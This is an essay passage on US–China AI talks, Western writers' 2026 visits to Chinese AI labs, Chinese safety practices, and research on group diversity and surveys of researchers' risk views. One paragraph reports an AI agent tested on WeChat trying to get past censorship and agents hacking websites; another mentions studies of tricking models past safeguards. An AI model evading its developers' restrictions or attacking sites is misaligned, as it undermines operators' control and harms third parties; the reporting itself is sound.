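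U.S. and Chinese officials have discussed AI at least once, in September, and their leaders have discussed it since, but there is no public confirmation that the new dialogue has held its own meeting, which was scheduled for November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. On November 24, in a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month and proposed that it next consider what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

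Nothing links the Sanders panel to any of these talks. At the panel, Sanders cited a newspaper report from the week before that AI safety would be on the agenda in Beijing, so the plan was older than the panel. A likely cause of the talks is Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed officials in both countries in April. The agreement on military decisions resembles Zeng's remark that nobody should let AI control nuclear weapons, but he had made that point at the UN three years earlier. Xue may have influenced the Chinese side as a government adviser, but he would have had that access without appearing on Capitol Hill.

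## Western writers' visits to Chinese AI companies in 2026

On the day of the Sanders panel, a group of American and British writers and researchers was in China to meet the engineers who build the models. The panel had included no such engineers. SAIL Media organized the nine-day trip to Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. In Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), Kevin Xu, one of the travelers, lists their hosts, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and the AI teams of ByteDance, Xiaomi and Ant Group. Xu estimates that the group met researchers from about 85 percent of China's leading AI developers. Some meetings took place in large conference rooms, others over pizza or in hotel lobbies.

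About 30 percent of the travelers spoke Mandarin. Several of the travelers published accounts of the same meetings. Agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the writers met only a few people at each company and some read one another's drafts. They still disagreed about why the engineers said so little about AI's effects on society.

### Why the engineers said little about society

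Nathan Lambert works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and many Chinese engineers already knew his work. In *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in Interconnects, he describes his hosts as warm, modest and devoted to building the best model they could. He asked them about the economic disruption AI might cause, its long-term risks and how models should behave. Far fewer of them had developed opinions on these subjects than American researchers had, and his questions often met with "a simple confusion". One researcher referred to the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China and lawyers run the United States.

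Xu heard much the same. When the visitors asked for a definition of AGI, several researchers at different companies answered, "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" They seemed cheerful about it. Many of them were doctoral students in their mid-20s on internships of a year or two, with full access to data and computers. Leading American companies seldom use interns this way, so the visitors were partly comparing Chinese students with older Americans who had more time to form opinions.

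Lambert first attributed the engineers' silence to their "extreme humility" and wrote that they did not want to comment on matters they were not informed about. He corrected the essay on May 7 and now attributes the silence to upbringing and education in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be organized. He added that humility could still play a part.

The correction changes how a Western interviewer should interpret a short answer. A modest engineer might talk freely with some encouragement, but one who has learned to leave such questions alone may have no ready opinion or may prefer not to share it. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, suspected that the researchers were being cautious. In *Mandate of AI*, she points out that the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are working toward AGI, while their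 researchers told the visitors only that they wanted AI to replace them. She calls this "the wisdom of what not to say" in front of Westerners who might write it down. Xu's more practical explanation is that ordinary researchers in China have no way to influence AI policy, so they see little point in spending time on it.

The meetings don't provide enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. The identical answers fit Wang's suspicion, but they could also be a common joke in the industry. The blog post in which Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek broke off for fear of the censors supports her suspicion somewhat.

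Matt White of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, traveled with the group for part of the trip and still favors humility as the explanation. In *Eight Days in China*, he also reports that nobody he met described their work on AI agents as a way to replace colleagues. That is hard to reconcile with what Xu and Wang heard, and another traveler met an engineer at Moonshot who worried about the job market. White may have had different conversations, but someone who read only his account would think Chinese engineers hardly consider job losses.

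### A reply from inside a company

Lambert's essay described Chinese developers as respecting one another and behaving more like an ecosystem than like rival tribes. In the comments, someone who claimed to work at one of the companies replied that the tribalism was real and that people had probably not wanted to show it to a visitor. White had heard of such rivalry within one company, where two teams worked on the same problem and refused to share their results.

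The commenter also doubted that China's engineering culture was enough to build superintelligence, which they said would need people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence". In practice, the commenter added, a pure engineering mindset and "power" often overwhelm broader thinking about society, politics and morality. The comments on the Interconnects essay also include the point that many Chinese scholars do debate the ethics and economics of AI, but seldom with the engineers.

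Nobody can check where the commenter works. If the claim is true, at least one employee had the kind of opinion that Lambert had looked for and not found, and shared it anonymously, in writing, with no colleagues present. Western organizers who want to know what engineers think could offer them a similar way to respond, since they usually ask them to speak in public under their own names.

### What the hosts wanted from the visit

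Alex Colville was the most skeptical of the travelers. He wrote the China Chatbot newsletter for China Media Project and was about to join the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). According to his ASPI speaker biography, *Alex Colville*, he had investigated how Chinese state propaganda spreads into open-weight models, so he was probably more alert to political messages than Lambert was. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, he warns that the people he met were doing their best to make a good impression.

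Colville's best evidence is an article about the trip in The Beijing News, which quoted an anonymous person the group had met. This person said that the visitors had no more practical experience than their Chinese hosts, and that only top American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The person also called the exchange "a good opportunity to spread the influence" of Chinese models overseas, and hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would notice and adopt them.

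Wang noticed the same interest in American approval. Almost every company seemed flattered by the visit, and most showed the group screenshots of compliments from famous technology figures such as Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Zixuan Li, who directs product and AI strategy at Z.ai, had explained the reason six months earlier in a ChinaTalk interview, which the podcast The Cognitive Revolution republished as *China's AI Upstarts*. Chinese technology media follow what prominent Americans say about Chinese models, and Chinese business customers pay attention to a company's reputation abroad, so American praise helps sell models in China. Lambert's essay soon received this kind of attention when the popular Chinese technology account 量子位 told its readers that he saw the Chinese AI scene as "basically paradise".

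A company seeking publicity from Western visitors has a reason to exaggerate its safety work, so remarks that play it down are more believable. But Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand specialize in open models, and the hosts may have thought technical skill would impress them more than caution would.

The visitors held back too. Xu writes that they did not press their hosts about smuggled chips because they did not want to be "naughty guests". Colville found the formal conference rooms unsuitable for sensitive political questions. In one of them, a respected Chinese policy expert said safety researchers were concerned that individuals could now drive progress in frontier models, which companies had once controlled. When Colville asked whether open-source AI worried the expert, the expert paused briefly, said no, and gave the official position that open source helps poorer countries develop.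 Colville gathered from private conversations that people would see a problem if bad actors obtained a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos.

Foreign visitors to China in the summer also heard prepared messages. A reporter toured companies and institutes in Shanghai and Hangzhou with foreign guests for the South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026). The reporter concluded that the two countries were now competing for soft power, including the power to frame the ethics of AI. At Ant Group, the head of the model safety team told the reporter, "We govern through development, and develop through governance," which gives little information about how Ant tests a model. The newspaper disclosed that its owner, Alibaba, is affiliated with Ant.

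### Safety work at the companies

The group met researchers at Moonshot, a visit Kai Williams describes in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*. Moonshot was among the most research-minded companies on the trip, yet its engineers told Colville that AI safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence because Moonshot had too few computers to come close to building it. One engineer was more worried about jobs than about human extinction.

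The argument about computing power has weakened since then. Moonshot may never build superintelligence, but a chip shortage has not kept it from coming within months of the leading closed models.

Colville also met engineers who took a more immediate problem seriously. One developer who trained AI agents said the hardest part was stopping an agent from hacking websites. Their team had written its own safety framework, drawing partly on work by METR. Engineers had been working on such problems for months before the CAC published its guidance on agents. When Colville tested an agent on WeChat, it tried to get past China's internet censorship to find information. An agent that breaks rules its developers expected it to follow is a small, present-day example of the loss of control that Western researchers fear, even if the engineers who deal with it never mention superintelligence.

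White concludes that safety work at the companies is "present, not dominant". Most of the major companies have safety researchers, and he considers their work genuine, but it deals mainly with moderating content, complying with regulations and preventing misuse. According to The Straits Times, warnings of an AI apocalypse feel remote and Western to many people in China.

In February 2026, company insiders defended this approach, arguing that Chinese developers reduce the risks of AI in their own way and that foreigners should not judge them by Western standards (The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*). They had commercial reasons to respond. More than ten countries had banned or restricted DeepSeek over the previous year, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*.

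The defense is reasonable for risks that depend on local law and customs, such as how a chatbot should speak to children, but not for risks such as help with making biological weapons, which is equally dangerous in any culture.

### Nathan Labenz's visit in July

Nathan Labenz, an American who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July at his own expense and asked about safety more directly. In the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China*, he does not name the people or organizations he met, which protects them but prevents listeners from checking what they said. He also missed some of the frankest closed meetings because organizers thought participants would be more comfortable without a podcaster.

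Labenz wanted to refute the common American argument that China does not care about AI safety, but he began with evidence that partly supports it. Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. A website run by Concordia AI scores 47 frontier models on capability and safety. The American safety group FAR.AI has studied how easily users can trick models into ignoring their safeguards. Both found OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Labenz argues that most of the gap would disappear if Chinese companies were compared only with the other American ones. Anthropic sponsored the episode, so he had a possible conflict of interest in praising the company, but Concordia AI's and FAR.AI's findings do not depend on his opinion.

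Labenz heard mixed reports about how much the companies care about safety. Concordia AI reviewed ten major Chinese developers and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation with at least one model, but not with every model. Labenz's impression was that established companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Ant did more on safety than start-ups, perhaps because they have more money and more to lose. At one large technology company, senior managers insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological ones. They also used an AI agent to monitor the American debate about AI safety and send them a daily report.

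Labenz suspects the start-ups reason that American companies have already released equally capable models without disaster. This is a poor argument for releasing open weights, because the American companies could block users who misused their closed models.

It is also unclear how closely the CAC controls the companies. Colville heard that the regulator was leaving developers fairly free for the moment, while Labenz learned that companies deal with it every week and sometimes every day. Both accounts could be true, because companies may talk to the CAC often about getting a chatbot approved while their engineers still make the decisions about training.

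Labenz considers China's lack of independent safety organizations the biggest structural difference between the two countries. In the United States, a few people with an unpopular idea can found a non-profit if they persuade one wealthy donor, and much of the field of AI safety began that way. Chinese non-profits need more official approval and mostly provide conventional services. Concordia AI does some of the same work as the American groups, but universities produce most of China's safety research.

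An American engineer who becomes alarmed can leave a company and join a group that publishes criticism of it. China has few such groups, so Western organizers looking for a Chinese expert on AI risk usually find a professor.

Professors have careers to consider and tend to avoid speculation. Labenz asked one who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, or read the scenario "AI 2027". The professor said no to both, called the scenario "too political" and asked in surprise whether Americans really did such things.

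Chinese safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI's database. Much of it resembles Western work. Labenz attended the launch of a safety center at Tsinghua University, where speakers named London and Berkeley centers as models and cited research by METR and the UK AI Security Institute. He could find no English-language coverage of the event.

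### English-language interviews with company staff

A recorded interview lets an audience hear an employee's own words. In October 2025, for example, ChinaTalk recorded an interview with Li, who had studied AI safety at MIT and could discuss it if asked. His three interviewers, including Lambert, asked mostly about products, hiring, open source, chips and working hours.

They did ask whether people at Z.ai worried about users becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. Li had just read OpenAI's account of how it tried to make ChatGPT less addictive, and his colleagues discussed such news. But he said that Z.ai's models were not yet as good as the best closed ones, so "we need to chase first". He added that work on a model's behavior would be out of date by the next version, because new training can change the behavior dramatically. That is true, but it is a reason to repeat the work for each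 version. Companies that wait until they have caught up may never start this work if they remain behind.

Lambert asked about long-term fears about AI. Li replied that software developers feared AI most because they used the strongest tools, and that they feared for their jobs. Lambert noted that many influential people in America worried about far more than jobs. Li said he knew this from his time at MIT but did not say whether he agreed.

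Li also said that Z.ai releases a model within several hours of finishing its training. In that time, the company runs some evaluations and prepares benchmark results and perhaps a blog post. Lambert answered, "I love it," and the conversation moved on to marketing. It should have turned to the most important safety question of the interview, which was what a few hours of testing could reveal about a model that the company could never withdraw.

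The interviewers also did not ask about the safety commitments Z.ai made at the Seoul summit. The organizers had approached other Chinese companies, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that their absence may not have meant a lack of interest. According to Labenz, the Chinese signatories have never published the risk frameworks they promised. He guesses the reason is that Chinese companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job. Li might have been able to confirm that or give another reason.

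Former employees may be able to speak more freely. Zhang Chi left ByteDance's main AI team for Peking University in 2026 and discussed his former job in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. The program's summary covers the company's two-hour naps, the shortcuts Chinese developers take to catch up, and his belief that the gap with America is widening, but not safety. Interviewers who want to improve debate about safety may need to raise the subject themselves.

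### Do senior academics speak for the engineers?

After the trip, Colville questioned whether university scientists such as Andrew Yao, who has signed every IDAIS statement, represent the companies that build AI. If they do not, Western audiences who hear mainly from them will overestimate how much Chinese developers worry about superintelligence.

Colville's doubt seems justified for the start-ups. Moonshot's engineers dismissed work on a danger that Yao considers urgent, Li wanted to catch up first, and Xu found that researchers at several companies expected the government to keep AI safe. Large companies may be closer to Yao's view, since the managers Labenz met spoke strongly about catastrophic risks. But they were senior people addressing foreign guests, and it is easier to talk about risks than to delay a product because of them. In December, Thorbecke (2026) argued in the Bloomberg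 column *The AI arms race has a new front* that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue, so opinions from the spring may already be changing.

The visiting writers also lacked a representative sample, because they met mostly young researchers whom the companies were willing to present. An anonymous survey of staff, conducted in Chinese, would be much better evidence than a professor's signature or a visit to a company such as Moonshot.

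Western scientists do not represent their own industry very well either. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are more alarmed about AI than many American engineers, but that does not make them wrong, and few Western audiences reject their arguments because of it.

Whether this matters depends on what a Western listener wants to know. An engineer can best explain how a company tests a model and who can stop its release. But if Xu is right that engineers leave safety to the state, a professor who advises the government may be a better guide to future rules.

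Chinese visits to Western AI companies have so far done little to make Chinese engineers more visible. In October, a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). The delegates knew Chinese safety research well, but Concordia AI does not build frontier models. China's travel restrictions on leading company researchers make it harder for engineers to go themselves.

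### Podcasts and the route to fame

Lambert noticed that China has no equivalent of the big American podcasts of Dwarkesh Patel and Lex Fridman, which turn scientists into stars. Guests talk for hours, and the prospect of an invitation gives ambitious researchers a reason to develop opinions about the future. White adds that Chinese companies prefer to celebrate the team or the model. A Western producer looking for a Chinese guest therefore has few well-known engineers to choose from.

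A reader of Lambert's essay objected that China does have such an interviewer, Zhang Xiaojun, who conducts interviews in Chinese. The reader described her as "like a more intelligent Lex", but did not know of a convenient way to listen in English. One interviewer is not the system Lambert had in mind, but her work suggests that some of the people missing from Western debate already speak publicly in China and that the obstacle is translation, as it was for the articles that ChinAI and ChinaTalk brought to English readers. Her guests are also not performing for foreigners, though they still have to consider the censors.

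Fame can be risky in China, as Jack Ma's disappearance from public life showed, but some engineers take part in the Western debate without becoming famous. *Topology of "China AI"*, an interview, identifies one of them only as H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. He reads X when he wakes up, and before driving to work he argues on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people have discussed the dangers of superintelligence for years.

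## Whether a wider range of speakers improves a group's judgement

People who want to hear more from researchers in China usually assume that opinions from a different background make the discussion more accurate. There is an exact rule for when this is true in the simplest kind of discussion, where each person estimates a number and the group takes the average.

### Errors and averages

The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. The variance is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's own average. If the truth is t, the n members say x₁ to xₙ, and their average is m, then

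(m − t)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

The economist Scott Page uses the name "diversity prediction theorem" for the fact that the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates. This is algebra, so it holds for any set of numbers. Each member's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring that sum produces cross terms, which cancel across the group because differences from an average add up to zero.

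Suppose the true value is 3 and three members of a panel estimate 12, 10 and 11. The table shows what happens when a fourth member joins.

| Fourth member says | Group's average | Average squared error of members | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no fourth member) | 11 | 64.67 | 0.67 | 64 |
| 2 | 8.75 | 48.75 | 15.69 | 33.06 |
| 11 | 11 | 64.5 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 19 | 13 | 112.5 | 12.5 | 100 |
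| −21 | 3 | 192.5 | 192.5 | 0 |

A newcomer who says 2 is nearly right and cuts the group's squared error by almost half. One who says 11 leaves the group's error unchanged, whether out of agreement or caution, so adding a speaker who hides a different opinion does not make the group more accurate. One who says 19 adds almost as much variety as the one who says 2, but makes the average worse because 19 is wrong in the same direction as everyone else's estimate, and by more.

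In the last row, the newcomer says −21, which is further from the truth than anyone else's answer but makes the average exactly right. In this group, any answer between −53 and 11 would bring the average closer to the truth. A newcomer therefore need not be more accurate than the others, but must differ from them in the right direction. Nobody knows the true chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, so we can't tell in advance whether a new speaker on that subject would improve the group's average, as an answer of 2 does here, or worsen it, as 19 does.

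Adding a speaker cannot improve a group's average estimate if that average is already correct. If the true answer is 3 and three people say 1, 3 and 5, a fourth estimate will either leave the average at 3 or move it away. Real audiences also give some speakers much more weight than others. Suppose the three people's estimates instead average 11, a squared error of 64, and a newcomer says 2. Giving all four equal weight would reduce the squared error to 33, but giving the newcomer only a twentieth of the total weight would reduce it to 57. Scientists who sign several joint statements may instead get too much weight, because readers may count one estimate several times.

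### The claim that diversity trumps ability

Much of AI safety is finding solutions, such as a test that a deceptive model can't pass, and averages don't help with that. The best-known argument for diversity in problem solving comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, and consists of a simulation and a theorem.

In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as (1, 4, 11). This solver checks the point one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same for four places ahead, then eleven, and repeats the steps until none leads to a higher value. In a team, the second solver starts where the first got stuck, and they take turns until none can find a higher value. There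 are 1,320 possible solvers. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best reached an average value of 92.56, while teams of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The best solvers resembled one another, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

The advantage was small, and smaller still for teams of 20. The solvers also differed very little in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The simulation is therefore relevant to choosing among people of about equal ability, which may describe authors at a conference like NeurIPS, but it gives no reason to prefer a novice to an expert.

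The theorem concerns a set of possible solutions, one of which is the best. It assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best one, that every other solution can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is better on average than the rest. If these assumptions hold and the randomly drawn pool of solvers is large enough, a random team from the pool will beat a team of the same size made up of the pool's top performers.

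Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with a die. Suppose there are six different solvers, one for each face. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, and by assumption the six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly produce at least fifty copies of the single best solver, so the "best fifty" are all the same. The mixed team does better because the fifty copies get stuck wherever one copy would.

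Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, objects that this merely restates the assumptions. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and ten people who paint a house won't all paint the same wall. Thompson also found an error in the theorem, which fails if two solutions have the same value because solvers can then switch between them without making progress. Ruling out ties easily fixes this, but the repaired theorem still doesn't apply to the simulation, where all the solvers can get stuck at the same point.

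Thompson then reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson concluded that randomness had caused the original result. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve a search.

The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the measure was flawed because it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Singer instead counted the different steps among a team's members, and diversity measured this way did explain the random teams' success. Other philosophers reproduced the simulation's result but questioned what it shows about experts. On a circle of random values, a solver who does best on one problem has no particular advantage on the next. When neighboring points have similar values, skill carries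 over between problems, and teams of top performers do much better.

*The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022) makes a related criticism, that the task is too simple for "ability" to mean much. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when. That seems right. Singer's reply answers one of Thompson's objections to the simulation, but nobody has shown that the simulation describes a committee. The sensible part of the idea is that capable people who get stuck at the same points can benefit from a colleague who gets stuck elsewhere.

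Hong and Page warn against treating nationality or ethnicity as a way of solving problems. Groups whose members have different identities may think differently, but they also often have more conflict and less trust. A researcher from China is therefore most useful to a Western team if the researcher's methods differ from the team's. Zhu Songchun's would, since he wants to build AI from small amounts of data. The methods of some engineers whom Western writers visited in the spring might not. Lingua Sinica reports that these engineers built their models with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code, although Anthropic blocks it in China. It also reports that they relied on Western evaluators such as Artificial Analysis to judge new models because they did not trust Chinese benchmarks. If those evaluators overlook a danger, the engineers who rely on them may overlook it too.

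### Communities that agree too soon

More contact can also make people think alike. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this danger in models published in 2007 and 2010. In these models, a small community of scientists repeatedly chooses between two methods without knowing which one works slightly better. Each scientist uses the method that currently seems better to them, then revises their beliefs by the rules of probability, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

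The community learns about a method only while somebody is using it. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better method at once, and nobody will then produce the data to correct the mistake. If the scientists form a ring in which each hears from only two neighbors, misleading results spread more slowly, and someone usually continues with the better method long enough to show its value. Zollman found that the ring reached the right answer more often, while the fully connected community reached a decision faster.

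Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a large American study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Two Australians revived it in the early 1980s and turned out to be right. Stubbornness can protect a good idea just as poor communication can, because a very confident scientist will ignore a few bad results. But a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree on anything.

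Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that the effect appears only when there are few scientists, little data and hardly any difference between the methods. On easier problems, full contact between scientists is just as reliable and quicker. AI safety may well be one of the hard problems, since nobody has yet seen a superintelligent system and researchers have to rely on small experiments instead. But speed matters too, especially if governments have as little time as the IDAIS scientists warned in London.

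Taken literally, Zollman's result supports leaving China's researchers partly separate, so that an idea abandoned in California can survive in Beijing. But separation helps only if the results of those who keep working on the idea eventually reach everyone else, as they do in Zollman's ring. A Western mistake can now spread to China within days, while a Chinese correction may go untranslated for a long time. Translating more Chinese work would bring corrections to the West sooner without spreading Western mistakes any faster.

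### What only one member knows

A newcomer can also bring facts that nobody else has, but groups are bad at using them. In the classic experiment, published in 1985 by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president. The full descriptions favored candidate A, who had eight good points, while the other two had four each. When all four students read the full descriptions, 83 percent of the groups chose A.

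In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the information so that each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each group of four still had every fact it needed, but only 18 percent of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile because group members can identify the best choice only by combining their separate facts.

Chance explains part of the failure. Suppose each student has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one student knows has a 30 percent chance of coming up, while one that all four know has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). Social habits add to this, since people tend to trust a fact more when others can confirm it, and to think better of the person who mentions it.

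In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 studies of this kind. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. They also spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew. Most of the studies used students and invented cases, so the size of the effect in a meeting of senior scientists is uncertain. It may be smaller, since scientists can gain reputation by telling others something new.

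Knowing each member's expertise and starting from disagreement may both help a group. Stasser and colleagues found that groups made more use of unshared facts when everyone knew which member was the expert on which candidate. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile and varied whether the members disagreed beforehand. Groups that began with disagreement made better decisions even if no member had started with the right answer, and did better still if one had.

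On Senator Sanders's panel, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng made many of the same points as the two Western speakers, as the hidden-profile experiments would predict. Zixuan Li told ChinaTalk how quickly Z.ai releases its models, which few outsiders knew, but the interviewers did not follow it up. A host would probably learn more by introducing a guest as the person who knows how a Chinese company tests its models, and asking about that first, than by asking for general thoughts on AI risk.

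### Do Chinese and Western researchers disagree about risk?

If AI researchers in China and the West hold similar opinions, a guest from China is more likely to repeat a view the group already holds than to add a different one. There is little survey evidence on whether their opinions are similar, and some of the newest surveys include too few people in China to help answer the question.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It had 272 participants, nine of whom worked for a frontier AI company. Of the 211 whose region is known, 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe and 17 in all of Asia. Even if all 17 had been in China, they would be too few for a reliable comparison.

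*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much larger survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. The survey went to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and the analysis covers 4,260 replies. About 8 percent of those who named a country worked in China, or roughly 300 people. That would have been enough for a rough comparison, but the paper gives no separate results for them. The questionnaire was also only in English, so it probably missed people less comfortable in English, who may be the least familiar with Western arguments.

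Respondents answered the survey question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Because the question allowed only one main worry, the other respondents may also worry about extinction. Still, O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and that journalists and policymakers should look for more diverse ones.

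This result weakens the case for China as a special source of varied opinions. A conference that usually invites people worried about superintelligence could hear quite different views from an ordinary researcher in Manchester or Ohio, who doesn't need a visa or have to worry about censorship. It would still need someone from China to explain how Chinese companies work.

An interview study published the same month, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), does compare places, though it warns that its data are too limited for firm conclusions. Interviewees who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread doubt there that AI could soon improve itself at a rapidly increasing speed. A professor from China said that people there considered the idea impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money." But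 researchers in Germany and Britain had similar doubts, and one contrasted this view with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". The main division may therefore be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarizes two earlier comparisons of China and the United States. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by leaders and found that some in both countries had expressed worries about AGI, intelligence explosions and loss of control. Such a collection can show that some leaders are worried about extreme risk, but not how many. Siddiqui and colleagues read more than 40 policy documents in their original languages and found that American companies defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese companies acknowledged such tests but had not adopted them systematically.

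Some apparent differences between countries may reflect how much researchers have read about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about basic ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. It is unclear whether knowledge raises concern, since people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject. If reading does change minds, some skepticism among both Chinese and Western researchers could fade as they encounter the arguments.

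Older surveys compare researchers by where they took their first degree, so they mix people working in China with Chinese-born researchers abroad. These surveys are out of date, but most of the available numbers come from them.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. In the survey, conducted in October 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Judging from the engineers at Moonshot who called safety research overrated, one would expect the opposite.

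Both differences are less reliable than they look. The "Asia" group includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and many of its members work in the West. People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than geography did. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people, and asked others how likely this was by given years. The first question produced a forecast of 17 years, and the second 34 years.

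An even older survey separates China from the rest of Asia. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports answers from 524 researchers surveyed in the autumn of 2019. Because so few of them worked in China, the paper leaves that group out of one comparison, and the figures below mostly describe Chinese graduates working abroad.

| Average answer | First degree from China | First degree from the US |
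|---|---|---|
| Trust in the Chinese government (0 to 3) | 1.30 | 0.14 |
| Trust in the US government (0 to 3) | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Trust in Tencent (0 to 3) | 1.59 | 0.54 |
| Trust in Google (0 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Importance of reducing risks from US–China competition (0 to 3) | 2.26 | 1.90 |
| Support for work on surveillance for intelligence agencies (−2 to 2) | 0.21 | −0.34 |
| Support for work on lethal autonomous weapons (−2 to 2) | −0.89 | −1.24 |
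| Familiarity with AI safety research (0 to 4) | 1.98 | 2.48 |

Most of the averages are based on 14 to 68 people, so small differences mean little. The difference in answers about competition between the two countries, for example, was not statistically significant. The surveillance question was about agencies in the country where the respondent worked, which for most Chinese graduates was not China, so it doesn't measure support for Chinese surveillance.

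Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents trusted various organizations to develop advanced AI in the public interest. The gap was by far the largest for the Chinese government, followed by Chinese companies. Someone educated in China would probably bring a different opinion to a Western discussion of that question. People living there could add direct experience, but they would also have the most reason to be careful about what they said. Honest differences of opinion about the government may therefore be the hardest for a Western audience to hear, while differences about technical risks are safer to discuss but may be small.

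China Brief's *Survey* polled 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent disagreed. The results give only a rough idea of what the next generation of researchers thinks, since not all of these students will go into research. No Western university took part for comparison.

None of these surveys put the same questions to large samples of researchers in both China and the West in their own languages. Anyone planning one should ask for reasons as well as probabilities, since two people who both say 5 percent may have quite different dangers in mind.

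### Public opinion

Polls of the public show a much clearer difference, and commentators sometimes use them as if they described researchers. In KPMG's survey, which Wang cites, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks was about twice as high in China as in the United States. A 2022 Ipsos poll found an even wider gap, 78 percent in China and 35 percent in the United States, according to *Survey*, the version of the student study on the Effective Altruism Forum. Worldwide, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

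Researchers in many countries are optimistic too. In O'Donovan and colleagues' mostly Western sample, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 percent of the British public. The questions differ from KPMG's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Western researchers seem closer to the Chinese public than to their own publics. Inferring researchers' opinions from public polls may therefore greatly overstate the disagreement between Chinese and Western scientists.

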